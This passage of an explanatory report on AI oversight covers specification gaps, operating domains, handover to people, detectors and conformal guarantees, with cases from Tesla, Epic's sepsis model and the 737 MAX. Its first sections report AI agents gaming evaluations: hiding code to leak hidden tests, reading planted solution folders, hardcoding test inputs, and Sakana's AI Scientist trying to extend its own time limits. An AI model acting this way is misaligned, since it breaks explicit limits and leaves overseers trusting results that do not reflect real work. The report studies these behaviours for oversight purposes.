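The same gap appears when customers specify a system in words. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, wrote an automatic check for each, and tested language models with prompts that stated only some of them. The models often met the unstated requirements, but inconsistently, and this behaviour was more likely to degrade when the model changed. A customer can therefore come to depend on unstated behaviour and have no requirement to cite when it stops.

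### Meeting the measure and missing the intent

Specification gaming, which machine learning researchers also call reward hacking, happens when a system satisfies the stated measure but not the purpose behind it. In July 2026 it contributed to an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, encountered cheating when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any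 other public model it had tested with the same setup.

The model's estimated time horizon depends on how METR treats those attempts. If METR counts them as failures, its usual practice, the estimate is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and METR loses all its data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of these a robust measurement and says the wording of the tasks and prompts may affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.) Anyone using the time horizon to decide how closely to supervise the model would first have to settle what the tasks allowed.

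Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested how far better wording helps. For each of 89 command-line tasks, they put the solution and tests in a folder called "admin", which the agent could open. Software logged every access to these files, so nobody had to infer it from a transcript. With no added instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks. A general warning to avoid hacking vulnerabilities reduced this to 15.9%, and a hint about an information leak reduced it to 5.7%. When the prompt forbade the agent to access solutions or tests, the rate fell to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often with the general warning (59.8%) than with no added instruction (47.7%), and still opened them in 16.3% of tasks when the prompt told it not to read the folder.

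The 34.5% includes cases that are arguably not cheating. Roth and colleagues describe the folder's README file as a notice to keep out, but it only explains what the files are for. Claude Opus 5 read the tests in one task, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. Someone could fairly call that a gap in the instructions. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, is harder to excuse. Its prompt prohibited reading the folder's contents, but it had already run the scripts there, and it noted in its reasoning that the instruction prohibited reading them, not running them.

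The warning about the leaked files worked best, but it is the one a developer is least likely to need, because a developer who knew about the files would remove them. The general warning is therefore the realistic case.

An overseer can't plan around a single cheating rate, either. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on two other benchmarks. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the task's specification, so an agent can pass only by writing special cases for them. All four models did this in 78% to 100% of tasks. In EvilGenie, none gamed more than 2% of tasks. Of the four, GLM-5.2 gamed most often with the planted folder and least often on ImpossibleBench. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which includes several older models, reports rates from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Because the rate depends so much on the benchmark, those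 zeros are weak evidence of how the two Claude models would handle other loopholes.

When coding agents write programs, a person who relies on test results can accept one that doesn't meet its specification. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Each came with a written specification and visible tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined the same features without adding requirements. For a database, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test required both in one query. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their pass rate on the hidden ones was often much lower. The gap grew with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile, it widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code. One agent, asked for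 a compiler, produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too strong. Weaker models had larger gaps, as they would if they simply couldn't make the parts of a large program work together. The gap is better evidence of how far visible tests overstate quality than of why they do. In either case, an overseer who monitors the system through the measure it has optimised will notice fewer of its errors, which lowers d, the share of errors noticed, in the formula for errors left.

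### Reviewers and developers revise the standard

People also change their standards while applying them. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners build checks for a language model that picked out well-known people, companies and other entities in tweets. They graded the model's answers, and software used the grades to select automatic checks. The participants needed criteria to grade the answers but discovered their criteria by grading, and one said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

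Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any answer containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how the model behaved, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Participants also disagreed about what a criterion meant. All of them wanted no hashtags in the output, but for a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out and another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. Both got the same automatic check, which looked for the hashtag character and so matched only what the second participant wanted.

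A reviewer learns by adding criteria after she sees new kinds of error. Loosening a criterion to fit the output is riskier, because the system then influences the standard by which she judges it. Suppose 30 answers in 100 each list three entities, one of which isn't a proper noun, and the other 70 are flawless. If the rule requires every entity to be a proper noun, the failure rate is 30%. If she loosens the rule to allow one exception per answer, the rate is zero. A manager who saw only the two figures would think the model had improved.

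Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because people adapt them to the outputs they see. They compare this with teachers who revise a marking scheme as they grade. But their study was small, and participants had at most 40 minutes to invent standards for an unfamiliar task. A radiologist starts with professional norms and years of training, so her criteria probably drift less. Even published benchmarks can need correcting. The maintainers of the 89 tasks that Roth and colleagues used had revised 28 of them after reviews by other people.

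AI companies revise their standards as well. OpenAI has changed its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, several times since publishing it in 2024. In 2026, Anthropic replaced the constitution it had published for Claude in 2023 with a much longer one. An answer that complied with one version may violate the next. A reviewer who counts violations in March and again in September can compare the totals only if she applied the same version both times.

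### From a goal in ordinary language to an action

A person who gives an agent a goal in ordinary language usually writes no specification. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what the user asks an agent to do and what the agent does. The language model interprets the goal and breaks it into a plan, which tools then carry out. The user has delegated both the actions and what Passi and Singh call discretion, the judgement about which procedure to follow.

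A biologist might tell an agent to remove the outliers from her measurements and plot the rest. She may mean the readings from a faulty sensor, but the agent might plan to drop every value more than three standard deviations from the mean, which could delete the rare cells she is studying. The agent could also plan correctly but apply the rule to a file that contains some measurements twice. The plot would look tidy in every case, so to recognise an error, the biologist has to know what was in her request, what the agent added to it and what the tools then did.

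A system may not follow a constraint even when it is stated explicitly. In a 2024 case, the company Sakana AI built a system called the AI Scientist to automate research. The company set time limits on the system's experiments but didn't protect those limits from being changed. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

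Passi and Singh observed researchers testing agents in a computational biology laboratory, and they distinguish an agent's working from a method. A method is an agreed way of doing a task that other scientists can reproduce or dispute. An agent's working is the series of steps it makes up as it goes and revises when a tool fails or a file is missing. Those steps may produce a correct result, but there is no standard for judging them until someone reconstructs them and compares them with accepted practice.

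### Were specifications ever complete?

Some of the reasons why traditional evidence doesn't carry over to machine learning also apply to other software. *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* (Neogi, 2024), a presentation by a NASA researcher, lists several. Developers struggle to state precise, measurable criteria, a limited set of tests says little about other conditions, and a rigorous process doesn't guarantee a good product. Neogi adapted this list from a 2007 National Research Council report on dependable software, which contrasted physical components with software in general. A beam that holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will also hold 15, but a program that works with inputs of 10 and 20 may crash at 15, whether or not it uses machine learning.

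Conventional specifications can also be wrong. MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's stabiliser software, by most accounts did roughly what its designers had specified. In Kroll and Berzins's terms, the flawed specification was a failure of validation, which tracing requirements to code cannot prevent.

Some of the difference between conventional and learned systems is therefore a matter of degree. Learned systems leave more cases open, and coding agents write more than anyone can read. A more fundamental difference is how gaps in the specification get filled. Programmers filled the gaps in conventional specifications, perhaps badly, and left code that a colleague could inspect and question. The optimiser fills the gaps in a training procedure, and D'Amour and colleagues' 50 classifiers show that the result can depend on a random seed. Because no person chose that result, nobody can give the reason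 for it.

The other difference is that a coding agent that repeatedly runs visible tests and revises its work is searching for ways to pass them, and some of those ways don't do the job. The finished pump software does not search for ways to pass its tests without stopping the motor. Human programmers have also written code only to pass a test, so an old problem in supervising contractors now applies to machines too.

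Oversight still does not need a complete specification. None exists for the radiologist's own judgement, but hospitals can check her work, and the CT tool's, against second readings and what later happens to patients. Oversight can work if the overseer has some standard that the system did not optimise for and that she can apply before an error does harm. The radiologist often has such a standard, but a person who receives 50,000 lines of code with a report that all tests passed usually doesn't.

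### Partial substitutes

Even if developers can't specify everything a system should do, they can state a few properties it must never violate. An infusion pump with a learned dosing algorithm, for example, could have a hard upper limit on the dose. Kroll and Berzins explain that any learned behaviour within such limits can be claimed to be safe, provided the assumptions behind the limits hold. A dose limit calculated from body weight doesn't protect the patient if the recorded weight is wrong, or if a dose below the limit is harmful. The limit also has to be enforced by conventional software or hardware. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 16.3% came from a rule that existed only in the prompt, whereas file permissions could have blocked access to the folder.

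EASA's framework also requires developers to control how they collect, select and label data, and to show that the data represent the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it will work. An auditor can check this, and may find that data from a hospital's older scanners are missing from the training set. But good data do not determine the system's behaviour, as the 50 classifiers trained on identical data show. Neogi lists as an open question whether anyone can extract a usable specification from a dataset.

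A test suite can serve as a specification if part of it stays hidden from the system. SpecBench suggests that the hidden tests should combine features, not just repeat the visible tests with new numbers. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for each property that matters in use, such as performance on an unfamiliar camera. Running these tests on several copies trained with different seeds shows which properties the training has left to chance. Tests miss whatever their writers didn't think of. They also become less useful if developers use them to choose between candidates, because the selection favours versions that suit the tests. In SpecBench, the coding agent Codex had its largest gap between visible and hidden test scores under a search method that always kept the candidate with the best visible score.

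Versioned behaviour documents help organisations deal with changing standards. Reviewers record which version they applied to each judgement, and when the standard changes, they regrade a sample of old outputs so that the organisation can separate a change in the system from a change in the rules. The version number won't reveal a change to the deployed model or settle what an ambiguous sentence means. Longer documents may not resolve the ambiguity either. *What Prompts Don't Say* found that putting every requirement into one prompt made models perform worse, because they have trouble following long, complex instructions. That finding concerns prompts, and documents used in training might work differently.

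People can review an agent's plan as well as its result. Passi and Singh identify four points when a person can step in: before delegating, at the planning stage, during execution and when the output arrives. If the biologist reads "drop values more than three standard deviations from the mean" before the agent starts, she can correct it in a sentence. If she saw only the output, she would have to notice that the rare cells were missing from a plot. Reviewing the plan won't catch the duplicated measurements, because that error arises during execution. Agents also often revise their plans when they meet an obstacle, so she would need to see the revisions too, and if she has to approve every one, the agent saves her much less time. Passi and Singh's evidence comes from fieldwork, which can show where such errors arise but not how many a review of plans would prevent.

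## Known operating conditions and handover to a person

A specification describes correct behaviour under the conditions its writers had in mind. The radiologist, for example, can learn little from the makers' tests of the CT tool about a kind of scan that nobody tried. She can still rely on the tool if it meets only familiar conditions, or if it detects unfamiliar ones and passes those cases to her. Overseers often depend on this handover when they can't be sure that the tool will meet only familiar conditions. They can't examine every output closely, so they use handovers to decide which cases to examine.

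### Declaring the limits

The operational design domain is the set of declared conditions under which a system is meant to work. For a driver-assistance system, it might cover road type, weather, light and speed. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA defines it as a set of operating parameters, each with a range and a distribution, and adds that the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. For example, a camera that guides landing aircraft might work in daytime rain and on clear nights, but not in rain at night.

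A distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. It can happen inside the declared domain, for instance if a hospital's patients are mostly over 80 and the training data included only a few people of that age.

EASA also distinguishes outliers from novelties. An outlier lies outside the range of at least one declared parameter, while a novelty lies inside every declared range but would have fallen outside the domain if the developers had known to declare one more parameter. If the CT tool's domain covers ages 18 to 90, a 95-year-old patient is an outlier, which a line of ordinary code can detect. A patient with a new kind of metal implant is a novelty if the developers didn't think to declare a parameter for implants. A monitor that checks only the declared ranges will miss every novelty.

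### Autopilot on the wrong road

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a truck that was turning left across a Florida highway. The car was travelling at 74 miles an hour, and its driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found no sign that the car had detected the truck. The car's collision warning and emergency braking were designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for crossing traffic, so it did not warn the driver or slow down.

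The owner's manual said the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, which vehicles enter and leave by ramps, but this highway had ordinary junctions. The car could identify the type of road from GPS and map data, but Tesla didn't use that information to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads. The software classed the highway as "preferred" and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 miles an hour. Autopilot was active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and during that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

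NTSB staff concluded that Autopilot had worked as designed but was not meant for that type of road, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). The EDPS instead attributes the crash to unusual light and obstacles that were under-represented in the training data. These explanations call for different fixes. More pictures of white trucks would probably not have helped a system that was not designed to respond to crossing traffic, but a rule that disabled Autopilot outside limited-access roads would have prevented its use on that road.

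The NTSB recommended such a rule to manufacturers. Tesla changed the timing of its warnings after the crash, but in 2017 drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. After a later fatal Tesla crash, the NTSB again listed the operational design domain among the safety issues. In 2024 the road safety regulator NHTSA closed a separate investigation that had reviewed 956 crashes. The agency found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). By then Tesla had recalled the cars to add stronger controls, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

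Tesla had declared the limit and the car had the data to enforce it, so conventional code would have been enough. The missing restriction therefore had little to do with machine learning.

### A sepsis model in a new hospital

Sometimes nobody can tell from a system's inputs that it is operating outside the conditions in which it works well. The health records company Epic supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes across 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Sepsis developed in 7% of the patients.

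When researchers tested Epic's sepsis model in Michigan, it gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported between 76% and 83%. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Some of the gap between these results and Epic's may come from a different definition of sepsis, since Epic had relied on diagnoses recorded for billing. Whatever the cause, the model produced scores in Michigan just as it had elsewhere, and doctors learned how poor the scores were only because researchers compared them with outcomes.

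The pandemic brought a more abrupt shift. A second study by Wong and colleagues found that the model's daily alerts rose 43% across 24 hospitals in the spring of 2020, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off, a decision its clinicians made without any prompt from the model.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) reports another weakness in Epic's sepsis model. Over whole hospital stays, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when using only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when using only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have picked up doctors' suspicions from their orders. If so, it would be sensitive to any difference in how hospitals order tests. In 2022 Epic released a second version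 that hospitals can train on their own patients, which should reduce the initial mismatch between the model and the hospital, but not any gradual decline in accuracy afterwards.

### Why a classifier can be sure and wrong

A standard classifier does not tend to be unsure about inputs unlike any in its training data. Its softmax function divides a total probability of 1 among the answers it was trained to give. If the CT tool's only answers are "bleed" and "no bleed", it must label even a scan of a knee as one or the other, because all the probability is divided between those two.

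Extreme inputs can even raise a model's confidence. When there are two possible answers, the softmax probability of the leading one depends only on d, its lead in raw score. Suppose that d is proportional to an image's brightness and reaches 2 for the brightest scans in the training data, which gives a probability of 88%. A faulty scanner that produces images three times as bright as those raises d to 6 and the probability to 99.8%. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data and How to Mitigate the Problem* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that a common family of neural networks behaves this way when inputs move far enough from the training data in almost any direction.

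Engineers can calibrate a classifier so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 1,000 scans that a calibrated classifier labels with 90% confidence, it gets about 900 right. But calibration relies on past data, so if the mix of cases changes, labels given with 90% confidence may be right only 70% of the time.

A calibrated model can also be useless. If 7% of patients develop sepsis, a model that gives every patient a 7% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish patients who are likely to develop sepsis from those who aren't. The overseer needs the system's confidence to be lower on the cases it gets wrong.

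### Whether language models decline to answer

A language model can abstain, or decline to answer, in plain words, which a classifier with only two labels cannot do. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how well 20 models abstain in *AbstentionBench*, using 20 datasets that include ordinary questions with no known answer, false premises or missing essential details. Model size made little difference, and additional training in reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written prompt helped somewhat.

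Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual scoring of benchmarks encourages guessing. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a guess can only help. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points. Answering with 60% confidence then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model does better to abstain and score zero.

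In an example OpenAI published with the paper, its older model o4-mini got 24% of SimpleQA's short factual questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy alone would put the older model first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The example also shows that developers can greatly change how often their models abstain, so the AbstentionBench results may not describe the models of late 2026.

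Agents have more chances to stop than a model answering one question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 interactive sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. As tasks became more complex, the agent asked for clarification more often and users interrupted it more often, but the agent's questions increased faster. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

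This is encouraging, but a count of stops doesn't show how often the agent should have stopped but carried on. The reasons for stopping are more informative. Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In at least some of those cases, a well-timed question from the agent would presumably have made the interruption unnecessary. These figures leave out cases in which neither the agent nor the user stopped the work.

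Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the numbers. Claude also did the classifying, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying sessions. Nearly all of these sessions concern software, where an agent can often find a mistake by running the code, so the figures may differ for an agent that drafts contracts.

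### How long a person needs

A handover also has to leave the person enough time to take control. Researchers usually measure takeover time in a driving simulator. The car drives itself until a sound or message signals the driver to take over, and the researchers measure the time from that signal until the driver steers, brakes or takes the controls. *Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines results from 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual studies ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. Drivers took longer when holding a device such as a phone, and less time when the situation was urgent or they had practised.

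Many of those experiments staged an emergency, which makes people hurry. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control when nothing was wrong. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest needed more than 20 seconds, and a system designed around the median would give half of the drivers too little time.

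Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking back the wheel.

In the Florida crash, the NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, during which the Tesla covered about 345 metres. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the Tesla would have stopped in about 78 metres, so the driver would have had to brake within about 8 seconds of the truck coming into view. The median driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have braked in time if a warning had sounded as soon as the truck was visible. But the truck began its turn only after the Tesla had come over the rise, so a warning about crossing traffic would have come later. A warning about the type of road could have come several minutes earlier, when there was no hurry.

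Handovers from conventional automation have also gone badly. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic because ice had blocked the airspeed sensors and their readings disagreed. The software detected an abnormal condition and passed control to the pilots, as oversight assumes it will, but it did so when flying was hardest. The pilots misread the situation and stalled the aircraft, which hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

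### What a detector hands over

Suppose 500 of 10,000 cases are unusual. A detector catches 70% of the unusual cases and raises a false alarm on 5% of the ordinary ones. It hands 825 cases to a person, of which 350 are unusual and 475 are ordinary, and it misses the other 150 unusual cases.

More than half of the handovers are therefore false alarms, even with a false alarm rate of only 5%, because ordinary cases far outnumber unusual ones. If only 100 of the 10,000 cases were unusual, the same detector would hand over 565 cases, of which only 70, or 12%, would be unusual. The share of correct alerts in Michigan was the same. It would be understandable if clinicians who find nothing wrong seven times out of eight rushed their next check.

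A stricter setting reduces the overseer's workload but misses more unusual cases. If the detector catches 50% of the 500 unusual cases with a 1% false alarm rate, it hands over 345 cases, of which 72% are unusual, and misses the other 250 unusual cases. The right setting depends on how much harm a missed case could cause and how much time the overseer has.

The missed cases are particularly troublesome because they look like routine output to the overseer. If the system errs on 40% of unusual cases, the 150 it doesn't hand over contain 60 errors. An overseer who has learned to wait for handovers may check these cases less carefully than she would without a detector.

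### When the detector fails with the system

Developers often train a detector to recognise when a system is outside its known operating conditions, for example by measuring how far a new input lies from the training data. Critics object that the detector is also a learned system with the same training history, so a shift that causes errors in the main system may cause errors in the detector too.

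The critics have some mathematical support. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that in some broad settings no learning procedure can guarantee good detection of unfamiliar data, although a guarantee becomes possible if what those data look like can be restricted. Developers can rarely be sure that they have specified the restrictions correctly.

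In a recent case, a detector seems to have failed along with the system. Tesla's later driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, relies only on cameras, and a degradation detector is supposed to alert the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs them. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes an investigation, upgraded in March 2026, that covers about 3.2 million vehicles. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system had not detected common visibility problems, or had not warned of them, until immediately before impact. Tesla later updated the detector, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes under review. Investigators chose those crashes because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how often the detector works. They do show that it can fail when the cameras are impaired, because it depends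 on the same cameras for information about visibility.

The objection is weaker if the detector uses different information. A GPS receiver and a map can identify an unsuitable road in thick fog. A scanner's software can report its model number. The EDPS suggests that a system for welfare claims should pass a claim to a person if the declared income conflicts with the records. These checks are reliable because they cover only conditions someone thought of in advance, and don't have to recognise strangeness in general. They catch outliers, but a novelty will be missed unless one of them happens to catch it or a learned detector does.

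An imperfect detector can also do harm by appearing to work well. In the example of 500 unusual cases, suppose a new kind of case appears and detection falls from 70% to 30%. Handovers drop from 825 to 625, so the overseer's queue gets shorter, but missed cases rise from 150 to 350. To notice this, someone has to examine a random sample of the cases the detector let through. A sample of 200 would contain, on average, about three unusual cases before the change and seven after it. These checks do not depend on the detector, but they have to continue for some time because chance could produce such a difference in a single sample.

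### Deferring to whoever does better

The simplest rule for handing over is a confidence threshold: the CT tool passes on any scan on which it is less than 90% sure. This ignores whether the radiologist would do any better. Learning to defer, which Mozannar and Sontag (2020) develop in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trains the system to make that comparison. In its simplest form, the system should hand over case x if

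P(system wrong on x) > P(person wrong on x) + c

where c is the cost of the person's time, expressed in the same units as an error. Suppose that c is 0.02. On blurred scans the tool errs 15% of the time and the radiologist 20%, so the tool keeps them, unsure as it is. On scans taken after surgery the tool errs 8% of the time and the radiologist 3%, so she gets those.

The system has to learn its own error rate and the person's from past cases that record both the correct answer and what people decided. A tool that learned from senior radiologists may hand the wrong scans to a trainee. A radiologist's error rate may also rise if the tool sends her only hard cases all day. Because the tool estimates its own error rate from past data, learning to defer does not protect against unfamiliar inputs on which the tool gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

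### A guarantee and its condition

Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the true answer. The common version needs n calibration cases, which have known answers and were not used in training.

For each calibration scan, the developer calculates a score that measures how badly the true answer fits, such as 1 minus the probability that the tool gave it. She sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and finds the one in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the share of misses she will tolerate. Call that score q. For a new scan, the set contains every answer whose score is at most q. Then

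P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α

With 999 calibration scans and α = 0.1, q is the 900th smallest score. If the new scan is another draw from the same source, the score of its true answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions among the old scores, so the chance that it falls in the first 900 is 90%. This holds even if the network is poor or uncalibrated, though a poor network produces larger sets.

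This gives a natural rule for handover. If the set contains only "bleed" or only "no bleed", the tool reports that answer. If it contains both or neither, the scan goes to the radiologist.

The proof requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case would be just as probable in any other order. A new scanner breaks this condition because its scans come after the others and differ from them. The guarantee therefore no longer holds under the kind of shift that makes handover most necessary. Researchers have developed versions that reweight the calibration cases or adjust q as errors come in, but reweighting requires information about how the data have shifted, and adjusting q requires the true answers soon after each prediction.

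Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 scans are ordinary and 500 are unusual. If the sets contain the true answer for 95% of the ordinary scans and none of the unusual ones, the overall rate is 90.25%, which satisfies a guarantee of 90%.

The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the answers the tool reports on its own. Suppose that α is 0.1 and 40% of the sets contain both answers. Those sets always include the right answer, so all the permitted misses could fall among the other 60% of scans. One in six of the tool's single answers could then be wrong. A radiologist would therefore be mistaken to read "90% guaranteed" as meaning that nine in ten single answers are right.

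### A simple controller in reserve

Run-time assurance monitors a machine's physical state, so it doesn't have to determine whether an input is familiar. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes the basic design. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, runs the machine in normal use. If the machine is about to enter a state from which a simple backup controller could no longer keep it safe, a monitor switches to the backup. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the complex controller.

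Take a warehouse vehicle steered by a neural network, with a backup that can only brake. If the vehicle moves at speed v, braking slows it at a rate a, and the switch takes t seconds, then the monitor must act while the nearest obstacle is still at least this far away:

distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 10 metres per second, with a deceleration of a = 4 metres per second squared and a delay of t = 0.2 seconds, the stopping distance is 14.5 metres. The monitor can work without identifying whether the network is steering wrongly because of strange lighting, a bad training set or a bug.

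The method predates current AI. US F-16 fighters carry a system that calculates when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Here the pilot is the complex controller that the system guards against. EASA lists real-time monitoring with a traditional backup as one way to limit the risk from learned components whose behaviour developers can't fully explain, but says this cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment.

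The formula's inputs still depend on assumptions about operating conditions. On a wet floor, the brakes might slow the vehicle at only 2 metres per second squared, and it would need 27 metres to stop. The monitor also has to detect the obstacle. If the monitor and the network share a camera, both may miss the obstacle, as may have happened with Full Self-Driving and its degradation detector.

With run-time assurance, the backup takes control within a fraction of a second, and the overseer can spend the next minute finding out what happened. That is far closer to the time drivers needed to steer steadily in Merat and colleagues' experiment. This works only if there is a safe state and a simple way to reach it. A warehouse vehicle can stop almost anywhere. If a driver ignored every warning, Autopilot in 2016 would stop the car in its lane with the hazard lights flashing, which on a fast road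 is safer than driving on but still dangerous. For a doubtful CT scan, there is no simple verified program to fall back on. The tool can withhold its answer and put the scan in the radiologist's queue, but the patient then has to wait until the radiologist reaches it.

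## Errors that an overseer can foresee and recognise

If the CT tool misreads a scan and doesn't hand it over to the radiologist, she can still catch the error in two ways. She may know beforehand that the tool is weak on scans of that kind and look harder, or she may see from the output that something is wrong. If the tool marked a bleed in the scanner's headrest, any doctor would recognise the mistake, though nobody would have foreseen it. A radiologist can easily foresee that the tool will miss some faint bleeds, but will find it very hard to recognise when it has just missed one.

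### Predictable to whom?

A system is predictable to a particular person if that person can foresee what it will do from the information they have. Whether a system is deterministic doesn't depend on who is observing it. A program that generates pseudorandom numbers is fully deterministic, but nobody can predict its output without knowing the seed. A chatbot that words its answer differently every time may still be predictable in substance.

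Average accuracy doesn't measure predictability. Suppose two tools for reading CT scans each misread 200 of 10,000 scans, so both are 98% accurate. The first makes all its errors on the 400 scans taken after surgery, while the second makes them at random across all 10,000. A radiologist who knows the first tool's weakness can reread those 400 scans and has a chance of catching all 200 errors. If she rereads 400 of the second tool's scans, she will come across about eight.

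### What the 737 MAX's pilots could not foresee

The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software followed a few fixed rules. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted and a sensor indicated too high an angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the indicated angle was still too high.

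Anyone who knew these rules and the sensor's reading could have predicted each movement, but the pilots didn't know the rules. AirInsight, an aviation news site, quotes a congressional finding that Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual hours after the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a redesign of the software. The FAA agreed. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors read about 20 degrees higher than the other, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

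Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a failure even if they hadn't foreseen it. Its safety assessment relied on crews readily noticing the unwanted movement and correcting it at once, without exceptional skill. Boeing therefore classed the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", and this grade determined how strict the safety requirements were. Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate the faulty sensor. In the real flights, the same bad reading also set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that the crews' responses differed from one another and did not match Boeing's assumptions.

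Boeing had some evidence of the difficulty. Fortune (2020) reports that in 2012 a company test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation. Federal guidelines assume a four-second response, according to Business Jet Traveler.

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew regained control of the same aircraft after the same fault occurred on its way to Jakarta. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening and told the other two to use the switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff, adds that the captain didn't mention those switches in the maintenance log. So the next crew lacked information that might have helped them.

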